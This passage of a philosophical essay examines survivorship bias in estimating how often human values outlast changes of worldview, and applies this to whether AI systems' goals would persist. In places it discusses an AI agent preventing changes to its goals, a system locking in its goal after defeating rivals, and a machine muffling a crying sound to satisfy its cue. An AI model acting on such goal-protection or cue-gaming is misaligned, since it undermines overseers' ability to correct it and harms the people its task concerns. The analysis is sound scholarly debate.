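Saatsi thinks that Laudan's argument avoids the turnover fallacy because its conclusion about success and truth is timeless and doesn't predict which theories scientists will replace. That defense isn't available for values, because whether a value survived depends on what happened to it over time. Anyone who counts surviving values therefore has to allow for turnover.

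### The missing base rate

In *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Magnus and Callender (2004) argue that both sides of the realism debate ignore the *base rate*, which is how common something is to begin with. Doctors make the same mistake. Suppose a test detects everyone who has a disease but also wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 in 1,000 will test positive, and only one of those is ill. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 2% chance of having the disease, but many people would guess 95% because they forget how rare it is.

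In the same way, if most successful theories of the past were false, success may be a poor sign of truth, or true theories may have been rare at the time. To tell which, one would need to know what share of all candidate theories was true, and nobody can list the candidates. Magnus and Callender ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were, given that it changed over time and between physicists. Saatsi has a related worry about counting theories that were both false and unsuccessful, since it isn't clear whether to include only the proposals of eminent scientists, everything in the journals, or something else.

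For values, the base rate is the share of exposed values in a fairly drawn cohort that survived. This is the figure we want, and we can't get it by studying only the survivors. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 100 values survived and 900 disappeared, and that 90 of the survivors and 450 of the others were deeply felt. Then only 90 of the 540 deeply felt values, or one in six, survived. Strong feeling still helped, since only 10 of the other 460 survived. But someone who studied only the survivors would see that nine in ten were deeply felt, and could wrongly conclude that a deeply felt value is fairly safe.

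Magnus and Callender also doubt that even a perfectly random sample of past theories would establish anything about present ones. They compare it to pouring half the balls from one urn into another and drawing only from the second. We can infer the first urn's contents from the draws only if both urns contain the same mixture. Similarly, discoveries about the mind may test a different mixture of values than astronomy and chemistry did.

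They advise giving up "wholesale" arguments about all successful theories and making "retail" ones about atoms or neutrinos, for which independent evidence exists. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that the charge against the realists fails because it treats theories like people picked at random for a medical test. This reply may answer the charge, but it doesn't help anyone estimate a survival rate, which requires defining a population and sampling from it fairly.

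### Forty entries from the dictionary

Moti Mizrahi tried to do this for theories. In a 2013 paper he searched four Oxford reference works for the word "theory", found 124 instances, and drew 40 at random. Scientists had abandoned 15% of them, or 27% if he included theories still in dispute. In a later paper he searched three reference works for "theory", "entity" and "posit", found 1,046 entries, and again drew 40. He judged that scientists now accept 32 of these, have abandoned 3 and are still debating 5. He concluded that the "graveyard" of abandoned theories may be a philosophers' myth.

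Random sampling improves on choosing examples by hand, but it represents only the theories included in the dictionary. A blog post, *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), points out that three of the four works in the first sample were apparently guides to contemporary science, which are likely to leave out most discarded theories. Mizrahi notes that such dictionaries do have entries on phlogiston and caloric. But if accepted theories were ten times as likely as abandoned ones to have an entry, the 32 accepted and 3 abandoned entries would imply a ratio of 32 accepted theories to 30 abandoned ones, a survival rate of only about half.

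The philosopher K. Brad Wray called Mizrahi's first results preliminary because the samples were so small, but the choice of dictionary matters more. With 3 abandoned entries out of 40, chance alone leaves the true share in the dictionaries between about 3% and 20%, whereas the choice of dictionary could push it to nearly half. Mizrahi also searched for the word "posit" in life-science articles published since 1982. He found 32 current posits in a sample of 50 results and observed that this was far more than the 12 on Laudan's list. This search is even more biased, because biologists writing since 1982 have had little reason to posit things their field had already abandoned, such as vital forces.

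Some of the labels are doubtful as well. Mizrahi classed jumping genes as debated, although Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize for discovering them in 1983. He classed epigenesis as abandoned, although biologists broadly accept its central idea, that an embryo's parts form gradually rather than existing in miniature from the start. One person sorting entries from dozens of specialties can easily make such mistakes, but these two matter because only eight entries fall outside the accepted column.

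A modern ethics textbook would be the equivalent of Mizrahi's dictionary for someone counting values. Random entries from its index would mostly be values that people still hold, even though the sampling would look rigorous.

### A protocol for values

A fair count starts with a place, a date and a population, such as English householders in 1650. The list of values should come from sources written by that date, before anyone could know which values would last. One good source is the Westminster Larger Catechism, which an assembly of mostly Puritan clergymen finished in 1647. It lists the duties each of the Ten Commandments requires and the sins each forbids. The sins include oppression and slander, but also usury, stage plays and undue delay of marriage. A modern writer asked to list human values would probably remember oppression but forget the delay of marriage.

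One kind of source isn't enough. A catechism records what the clergy wanted, a conduct book what ambitious people thought would make them respectable, a law code what people had to be stopped from doing, and a will what its maker would pay for. A historian could number the entries in all of these and draw from them at random, though the result would still hold only for the literate and those they wrote about. Repeating this for several dates would also help, since a single date may fall near a peak, as Vovelle's did for masses.

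The next step is to decide which values were exposed. Researchers should use the reasons people gave for a value before the starting date to judge which ontology it rested on, and evidence about people's beliefs to judge whether they later gave up that ontology. They should do this without knowing whether the value survived. Otherwise they will tend to assume that values that died rested on a mistake and values that lasted had a deeper basis.

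A historian can calculate a survival rate in two ways. The stricter count follows individuals who gave up the ontology behind a value, using their diaries, letters and memoirs, and would include few people. The other follows a whole population, which is much easier but mixes those individuals with people who never held the old ontology. Both are worth having, as long as anyone who publishes a rate makes clear which count it uses.

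The coders could then judge outcomes by comparing pairs of value descriptions with names and dates removed. Each description would include the value's verdicts on a fixed list of cases. Some pairs would be an old value and its supposed successor, and others would be two accounts of one value from the same decade, or two unrelated values. If the coders find accounts from the same decade hardly more alike than accounts three centuries apart, their judgments are too noisy to use. Two people should code each pair separately, under each of the rules for deciding when a value is the same. The blinding won't be perfect, since historians will recognise a description of purgatory even without its name.

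Each failure also needs a recorded cause, such as a discovery, a change of doctrine, a law, a war or a change in prices. Without this record, a reader would blame science for the loss of values that ended because of an act of Parliament.

Some cases will stay undecided, and the historian should report how many. Suppose that of 60 exposed values, 24 survived, 24 died and 12 could not be classified. Leaving out the 12 gives a survival rate of 50%. Counting them all as failures gives 40%, and counting them all as survivors gives 60%. This range describes what the historian knows more accurately than the single figure.

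### How many values is mercy?

The result also depends on how finely the historian divides values. On the narrow reading of Aquinas's list, modern concern for wellbeing agrees with three of the seven spiritual works of mercy and all seven bodily ones. Setting aside whether all of these were exposed, the survival rate is 100% if mercy is one value, because it kept ten of its fourteen verdicts. The rate is 50% if care of souls and care of bodies are separate values, because only care of bodies survived. It is 71% if each work of mercy is a value.

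None of these divisions is the correct one. The best a historian can do is adopt the original source's divisions before looking at any outcomes. Mizrahi did something similar in his first study. He couldn't say whether modern evolutionary theory was one theory or several, so he counted instances of the word "theory". This method is crude, but nobody can adjust the count afterwards to improve the result.

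Dividing values finely creates another problem, because values that rest on the same belief tend to fall together. People who rejected purgatory had no more use for masses for the dead, indulgences for the dead, or endowed chantry priests. A historian who records three failures there has really observed one. Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent cases a sample is worth:

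$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of values, $m$ is the number in each cluster, and $\rho$ measures how strongly the fates of values in the same cluster are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If 40 values come in eight clusters of five, and $\rho$ is 0.5, they provide only about as much evidence as 13 independent values. Likewise, if Denmark, Sweden and England all gave up purgatory in one Reformation, they are not three independent tests.

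Other values are still in dispute, such as the ranking of humans above other animals, which Rachels attacked. Counting such a value as a survivor because people still hold it would be a mistake, since they may later abandon it.

Medical researchers have a standard way to deal with this. Suppose that 20 values lost their ontology at various dates, and that five of them died within fifty years. Of the other 15, six lost theirs so recently that nobody can follow them any further. Of the remaining nine, three died in the next fifty years. Counting the six recent cases as survivors gives 12 out of 20, or 60%, and leaving them out gives 6 out of 14, or 43%. The *Kaplan–Meier* method uses each value for as long as someone could follow it, and multiplies the survival rates for the two periods:

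$$\frac{15}{20} \times \frac{6}{9} = 50\%$$

This assumes that the recent cases will turn out like the earlier ones, which may be wrong. But it requires the historian to specify what kind of survival the figure measures, which here is survival for a century rather than permanent survival.

### Forty invented values

The numbers in this example are invented because no real cohort is available. A historian follows 40 exposed values to the present and codes them under three of the rules.

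| Rule for "same value" | Survived, out of 40 | Survival rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same content | 8 | 20% | 10% to 35% |
| Overlap of verdicts | 18 | 45% | 31% to 60% |
| Same social role | 34 | 85% | 71% to 93% |

The intervals show how far chance could have moved each result. If the 40 values are a random sample from a much larger set, a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 60% could easily have produced 18 survivors. If they came in the clusters described above, and so gave only as much information as 13 independent values, the interval would widen to about 23% to 70%.

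The gap between 20% and 85% comes from the choice of rule, so a larger cohort would narrow the intervals without closing the gap. A critic who requires a value to keep the same content and a defender who requires only that it keep the same role could agree about every fact in the 40 histories and still disagree about whether values usually survive.

Even the middle figure hides something. Some values are *affect-anchored*, meaning that they have the support of feelings which arise whatever account of the world a person holds. Concern for a child in pain is the obvious example. Others are *theory-tied*, meaning that their object exists only if a particular account of the world is true, as with a soul's release from purgatory. Suppose the cohort contained 20 of each, and the 18 survivors by verdicts divided like this:

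| Kind of value | Exposed | Survived | Survival rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affect-anchored | 20 | 16 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| Theory-tied | 20 | 2 | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| All | 40 | 18 | 45% | 31% to 60% |

The pooled rate of 45% is a poor forecast for either kind of value, and it depends on the mixture of the two. If the historian had relied on books of advice for parents and drawn 30 affect-anchored values and 10 theory-tied ones, the same two survival rates would give 25 survivors, or 63%. If most of the list had come from a catechism, with 10 affect-anchored values and 30 theory-tied ones, they would give 11 survivors, or 28%. Two historians could publish these figures and argue about which of them had misread the evidence, when the results differed only because they had used different sources.

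Philosophers of science have moved in a similar direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, one of the questions behind the realism debate is whether some parts of theories are more likely to survive than others. In *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, Ruhmkorff prefers inductions about particular areas of science to a single induction about all of it.

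The split is informative only if the historian sorts the values before knowing which ones lasted. Otherwise, the historian could easily see that a value lasted and conclude that some feeling must have supported it. Independent evidence would help, such as whether the feeling appears in small children or in people who never had the old ontology.

A harder problem is that the affect-anchored values may never have been exposed, in which case they don't belong in the count. The medieval mother may have sincerely said she cared about her baby because it had a soul, but even without that belief she would have picked it up when it cried. A historian who counts only values that depended *mainly* on the discarded ontology might remove most of the first row of the table, and the survival rate would fall towards 10%. A historian who counts every value people justified by that ontology would keep the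 row. Anyone who publishes a rate needs to say which rule they used, because the choice changes the rate by up to 35 percentage points in this example.

### What existing data could supply

Counting words is the easiest way to study moral change over time. Kesebir and Kesebir (2012), in *The cultural salience of moral character and virtue declined*, searched a large collection of American books and found that general moral terms such as "virtue", "decency" and "conscience" became less common over the twentieth century. They also looked at words for fifty specific virtues, such as honesty and kindness, and 74% of those declined significantly. People can be honest without writing about honesty, so this result doesn't imply a survival rate of about a quarter. The findings fit a popular story of moral decline, which Michael Prinzing calls "perhaps overstated".

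In *Twentieth century morality*, Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019) tracked 304 moral words and word stems in English-language books from 1900 to 2007. They grouped the words into general morality and five domains, and scaled each word so that its peak year scored 100. General moral words and words about purity fell steeply until about 1980 and then rose sharply. Words about harm rose from about 1980, words about group loyalty rose for most of the century, and words about authority peaked in the late 1960s. The words about fairness didn't move together, which made them nearly useless as a set.

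The rebound shows why no judgment about the survival of a value people still hold can be final. A historian who stopped in 1980 would have concluded that purity had died out, and would have had to retract that conclusion by 2007.

These studies have a serious flaw as a source for a survival rate, though. Six present-day researchers built the original word lists by thinking of associations, synonyms and opposites for moral concepts, and a value that had disappeared by 1900 was unlikely to occur to them. The period studied also begins after the work of Copernicus, Newton and Darwin, so the studies miss most of the exposures that the robustness claim is about. And a word can become common because people are worried about something. The "group loyalty" list contains words for enemies, immigrants and terrorists, and words about harm became more common around both world wars.

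A better starting point is the Historical Thesaurus of English, which records when writers used some 800,000 words over 1,300 years. In *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2024) took about 6,000 words from its section on morality, then removed 261 that they already had from another list and the archaic words, which were outside the scope of their study. This left 1,722, so they must have removed around 4,000 archaic words, the ones a historian of lost values would want to read.

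Many of the lost words must have been synonyms, and a value can survive after the words for it fall out of use, so we can't conclude that two thirds of English moral values have died. But the thesaurus would let a historian list every moral word in use in 1600, including those now obsolete, and then investigate a random sample of the values they stood for.

Ramezani and colleagues also show why the investigation had to look beyond words. They object that earlier studies assumed moral words kept their meanings. Two hundred years ago "discrimination" meant telling one thing from another, and now it usually means treating people unjustly. Their own measure has a modern bias too. It scores how moral a word was in, say, 1850 by how close its meaning then was to the average meaning of 1,930 present-day moral words. A word for a duty that nobody now recognises could have been intensely moral in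 1850 and still get a low score.

Databases of past societies, such as Seshat, cover far more of the world than English books do. But they can rarely show that a belief was definitely absent, which was the central issue in the dispute over moralizing gods, and calculating a survival rate requires reliable evidence of both presence and absence.

Researchers have also tried building language models to stand in for people of the past. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built 18 models, one small and one large for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They wanted to help AI systems learn how moral views progress, so that the systems don't make today's moral mistakes permanent. The models also seem to offer a way to put questions to the villager who worried about her neighbour's soul.

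Unfortunately, a model standing in for the villager would already have been trained on modern text, because Qiu and colleagues started with Llama 3, a modern model, and trained it further on texts from each century. They also measured the models' values with 5,104 questions based on modern material, including a standard psychology questionnaire. Such questions might detect a greater emphasis on authority in a sixteenth-century model than in a twentieth-century one, but not a duty that no modern psychologist would think to ask about. Nearly all the historical texts are also in English, although educated people in thirteenth-century England mostly wrote in Latin or French.

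A model trained from scratch on nothing later than 1650 would be more useful for choosing a cohort of values, since its training data wouldn't show which ones lasted. A historian could ask it what was shameful and why, then check each answer against the original texts in case it was fabricated. The training data would still include only books that later people chose to keep and scan.

These projects study word use, changes of meaning and the training of AI systems. None of them tracks a list of exposed values to find out what happened to each one. Neither side in the debate over the robustness claim counted how many survived either, so neither had a measured rate to compare with the invented 45%.

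A pilot study wouldn't be expensive. The Westminster Catechism alone lists hundreds of duties and sins, and a few historians could sample enough of them to find 40 that were later exposed. That would be too few to distinguish a survival rate of 45% from one of 55%, but enough to distinguish 80% from 10% if the values were reasonably independent.

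## What does a corrected record say about the goals of AI systems?

Nobody has run that pilot study, but people already use the history of human values to forecast what will happen to AI systems' goals, and they reach opposite conclusions. Defenders of the robustness claim expect that a machine could learn a new physics and still pursue what its makers wanted. Others cite the same history to argue that goals change as understanding grows, so a machine probably won't keep the goal it starts with. Adding the missing failures to the record weakens the first forecast but supports the second less than one might think.

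The dispute is often about the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of an AI system that wants only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The thesis is about which minds are possible, so no survival rate for human values could refute it. History bears more directly on a companion claim that Bostrom calls *goal-content integrity*. An agent has a better chance of achieving its final goals if it keeps them, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom allows some exceptions, and he adds in a footnote, citing de Blanc, that an agent with a new ontology might restate its goal in the new terms.

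### A goal written in terms of phlogiston

Totschnig (2020) argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that a learning agent may well change its final goal, because the goal's meaning and validity both depend on the agent's understanding of the world.

The argument about meaning starts from an example by the philosopher Steve Petersen. An AI system that makes paper clips without limit will eventually use up all the paper and everyone who might clip it. What the system does next depends on whether it still counts a bent wire as a paper clip when there is nothing left to clip. Petersen thought engineers might avoid the question by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes instead. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on theories too. The definition of a metre relies on the concepts of light, a vacuum and a second, so a goal stated in metres is only as secure as the physics behind that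 definition.

Totschnig asks what we would do today with a goal that mentioned aether, phlogiston or vital force. Suppose an eighteenth-century chemist had left instructions to keep the air in a workshop free of phlogiston. Nobody can carry out those instructions as the chemist understood them. We could instead read them as the chemist would have written them after learning modern chemistry, but then we have to guess their purpose. Perhaps it was to keep the air breathable, and we should ventilate the workshop. Totschnig compares this to the long dispute over how to interpret political constitutions, and concludes that either reading would lead to a result different from what the writers had in mind.

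According to the argument about validity, a general intelligence would know that a goal has force only if it serves some value, so it would drop any goal for which it could find no such value. Totschnig considers this the stronger of the two arguments and calls it incontrovertible, but it looks like the weaker one. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he points out that a system could have a great deal of it without being moved by reasons of any other kind. Such a system might understand that nothing justifies its goal and pursue it anyway. The Reform rabbis who met in Pittsburgh gave up dietary laws they no longer thought binding, but they already cared whether a law was binding, and such a system might not.

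Failed reinterpretations support the claim that goals don't stay fixed. "Natural law" kept its name for centuries while its followers changed their judgments about rank and lending. Totschnig expects something similar of machines, whose goals might keep the same wording while their behavior changes. He claims only that a general AI "may very well" modify its final goal. A few clear failures are enough to make that plausible, so he hardly needs a corrected record. Assessing the robustness claim does require one, because that claim is about how often values survive.

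Totschnig goes further in his conclusion, saying that we needn't fear a paper-clip AI but can't hope to control a superhuman one. The first claim would require that dangerous goals nearly always change, and for the better. History gives little support for that. The ranking of human races outlived the great chain of being, which had justified it, and did a great deal of harm under its new justification.

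Survivorship bias can also distort the case that goals change. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats human history as weak evidence that goals grow with intelligence, as when an urge to explore the next valley becomes a project to map the cosmic microwave background. It concedes that our sweet tooth and sex drive have changed little. Rockets and abstract mathematics come to mind because they are impressive, and a list of such examples omits the drives that stayed the same or led nowhere.

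The failures most weaken the hope that a reinterpreted goal will preserve what its original holders cared about. When philosophers replaced the soul with the person, people kept most of their verdicts about responsibility but lost the priority of salvation, which a medieval villager would have said mattered most. An AI system could keep as many of its verdicts and still drop the one its makers built it for. The rule that a value survives only if its earlier holders accept the later version is almost useless for medieval villagers, but the makers of an AI system would naturally apply it, since they would be alive to object.

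### Can a mechanism replace a fair sample?

A known mechanism can justify an inference even from a biased sample, and this is the best reply to the objection that the historical record is selected. People who wanted to build aircraft could learn about lift from birds without counting the animals that had failed to fly. The same aerodynamics lets an aircraft lift a ton, which no bird can do. Similarly, if we knew *why* concern for other people outlived belief in the soul, we could check whether the same mechanism operates in an AI system and ignore the survival rate.

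This is a good reply if somebody has found the mechanism. A search limited to surviving values can easily find a trait that the values that disappeared also had. In the earlier invented sample, nine in ten surviving values were deeply felt, but five in six deeply felt values disappeared. A proposed mechanism therefore has to predict which values disappear as well as explain why others last.

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope thinks that a learner never has a single ontology, but many overlapping ones, and uses whichever suits the situation. A medieval mother might think of her baby as a soul at its baptism, as a body when it has a fever and as a mouth to feed after a bad harvest. Her concern for the baby already works in all three ontologies, so she could lose one and keep the concern. On this view, learning quantum mechanics adds another ontology, and people keep using the older ones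 in everyday life. Evolution can't have prepared humans for quantum mechanics, so Pope attributes the robustness of human values to ordinary learning and expects many kinds of learning system to be robust in the same way.

Pope's proposal implies that a value is most likely to die out if it works in only one ontology. Souls in purgatory appeared in only one, and the wish to release them died out among people who gave that ontology up. The Anjou donors' gifts to hospitals made sense to anyone who had seen a sick person, and that part of the practice lasted. Concern for salvation once played a part in law, medicine and farming, but all three took the soul for granted, so they didn't supply separate ontologies. Its loss among unbelievers therefore doesn't count against Pope's proposal.

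Research on people who explain the same illness by both a virus and witchcraft supports Pope's premise that people hold several ontologies at once. It also suggests a difficulty, because if an everyday ontology protects people's values from a new ontology, those values were never exposed to the new one. An AI system trained on human writing might well pick up many ontologies and share this protection, but an agent that replaced its whole world model, like the one in de Blanc's corridor, would not have it.

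Stuart Armstrong, who had doubted that people keep their true values through such changes, expects more trouble. He uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when a finer model replaces a coarse one and an old category corresponds to several new ones. *“Generalised” models* places moral ideas such as the importance of honor alongside the succession of physical theories from Aristotle's to quantum mechanics. Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian in the 1980s who was both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. When Yugoslavia broke up, such a person had to choose between loyalties that had seldom conflicted, and his earlier preferences did not settle the choice.

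Armstrong makes a similar point about contraception, which separated having children from enjoying sex. People asked beforehand which they really valued would have given mixed answers. He grants that humans have some skill at extending their values to new situations, along with many failings, but doubts that this purely human procedure would work all the way up to superintelligence. Our instincts come from evolution and experience of this world, and he compares them to our instinctive grasp of numbers under five. People had to invent addition to deal with larger numbers, and he would like to find an equivalent procedure for values.

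On this view, a value is at risk when new knowledge or power separates things that used to come together. Concern for a neighbour's soul covered both his peace of mind in this life and his salvation in the next, until the discovery that minds are mortal separated the two. Even love for a child might split if somebody could copy the child's mind. Pope's account suggests that this love is fairly safe because it works in so many ontologies, while Armstrong's gives no special reason to think so.

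Both accounts predict that the wish to release souls from purgatory would die out, so the most famous failures can't be used to choose between them. A cohort of values could help if coders, before learning which values survived, recorded how many independent ontologies each value worked in and how many separable things it combined. Until someone does this, the reply from mechanism depends on a mechanism that nobody has tested against the values that died out.

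### Feelings and learned concepts

Even a perfectly corrected survival rate would combine very different kinds of values. In the invented cohort, affect-anchored values survived eight times as often as theory-tied ones, so a forecast of whether an AI system's goal will survive depends on which kind the goal resembles.

Some evidence suggests that feelings make norms last. According to *On the Genealogy of Norms* (2022), sixteenth-century etiquette rules against disgusting acts were much more likely to survive than other etiquette rules of the time. This is closer to a fair test than most of the evidence, because it compares norms from one period and includes many that died out. But few rules of etiquette rested on a theory of the world, so science hardly tested them. It also matters who decides which acts are disgusting, since people who grew up with a rule against spitting at table may find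 spitting disgusting *because* of the rule. That would make the surviving rules seem more rooted in disgust than they originally were.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces human values to the needs of living things. An organism has to maintain itself or die, so natural selection has given animals internal signals that steer them away from danger in time. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it, and a person with the same reflex spits it out whatever he believes about chemistry.

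In Heylighen's view, large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no such drives. They absorb values from human writing and take their goals from their users' requests. If so, a language model's concern for a child in pain rests on a learned concept, without the feeling that supports the same concern in people. A father who gives up his theory of the soul will still be distressed when he hears his daughter cry, but a language model that revised its concept of a child would have no such distress to restore its concern. The survival of human values anchored in feeling is therefore poor evidence that such a system's goals would survive.

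Heylighen is more hopeful, arguing that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models because they learn values along with knowledge, and because an intelligence without values couldn't pick out what was relevant from an unmanageable number of possibilities. This may show that a capable system needs some values, but not that it would keep the same ones as its knowledge changed. If it learned the two together, a large change in its knowledge seems rather likely to disturb its values.

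Pope could object that most human values are learned as well. He thinks evolution supplied only simple reward circuitry, and values develop as this circuitry interacts with a person's surroundings. Developers might then give a machine some equivalent of the circuitry, but they would run into de Blanc's objection to goals defined by sensory inputs. Feelings can last through a change of ontology partly because simple cues trigger them, and such cues are easy to manipulate. A machine that always responded to the sound of crying might learn to muffle the sound instead of helping the child.

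Historians could defeat the argument that values need the support of feelings to outlast a theory by finding many values that were tied to a theory and lasted among people who gave it up. Belief in equal rights is a possible example. It may have owed something to the idea that God created all souls equal, and plenty of people who don't believe in souls now hold it firmly. If a fair cohort contained many such cases, a machine with only learned concepts would have better prospects of keeping its goals. But sympathy also supports equal rights, so a historian would need reason to think the belief could have lasted without sympathy.

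The argument would also fail if values anchored in feelings had died out about as often as values tied to theories, since feelings could then hardly explain why the surviving values lasted. Disgust at caste pollution, which some people have given up along with the belief behind it, probably doesn't count as a value anchored in feelings. To count, it would have to arise in people who never learned the doctrine.

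### Copies, training runs and chantries

The human and AI cases would still differ in other ways even if machines had feelings. Human values have changed largely because new generations replaced old ones, whereas a single system that keeps learning has to revise its own goal, as a convert does. A series of AI models is more like a series of generations if developers train each one from scratch.

A company can also run a huge number of copies of one system. If the copies all reinterpret their goal in the same way, they count as a single test, just as three failures that followed from rejecting purgatory counted as one. Human societies made their mistakes more independently. While English Protestants did without masses for the dead, people in Provence went on paying for them, so an error in one place didn't have to be repeated in the other.

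AI systems may also change faster than human institutions. The Catholic Church took 77 years to lift its ban on cremation, which gave it time to consider what belief in resurrection required, while a training run may last only weeks or months. A language model is also trained on text about atoms before anyone gives it a goal, so it doesn't have to discover later that people are made of them. A change of ontology that tested its goal would probably come from a discovery humans haven't made, and the historical record contains no such case.

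Human values also compete with one another, within a person and between groups, and Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their goals drift. An agent with a single goal and a strong reason to protect it might behave quite differently. Perhaps the closest human parallel is the donors who endowed masses in perpetuity. They set aside property so that their heirs couldn't spend the money on something else, and this often worked until Parliament dissolved the chantries.

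*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts that competition will eliminate narrow machine goals, roughly as Parliament abolished the chantries, because keeping a concept like "paperclip" coherent takes effort. The essay acknowledges that the prediction could fail if one system defeated all its rivals early and locked in its goal, but argues that such a system would still have to keep learning to stay in control. That argument is reasonable, though a system without rivals could spare a lot of effort to keep its goal coherent.

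However, an agent that wants to protect its goal through an ontology change must first decide which restatement counts as the same goal, and the rules for deciding when a value is the same give different answers. Similarly, a donor could oblige his heirs to pay for masses, but that wouldn't help them decide what to do with the money if they learned there was no purgatory.

Researchers could study some of this in AI systems. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that it would count against its view if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through major changes of ontology. Developers know what they trained a system to do and can save copies from before and after a change, so they can have far more evidence than historians have about the villager. But survivorship bias could affect this record too. If developers retrain or discard the systems whose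 goals drift, the public will mostly see systems that kept their goals. To calculate a fair survival rate, researchers would need the developers' records of unreleased systems.
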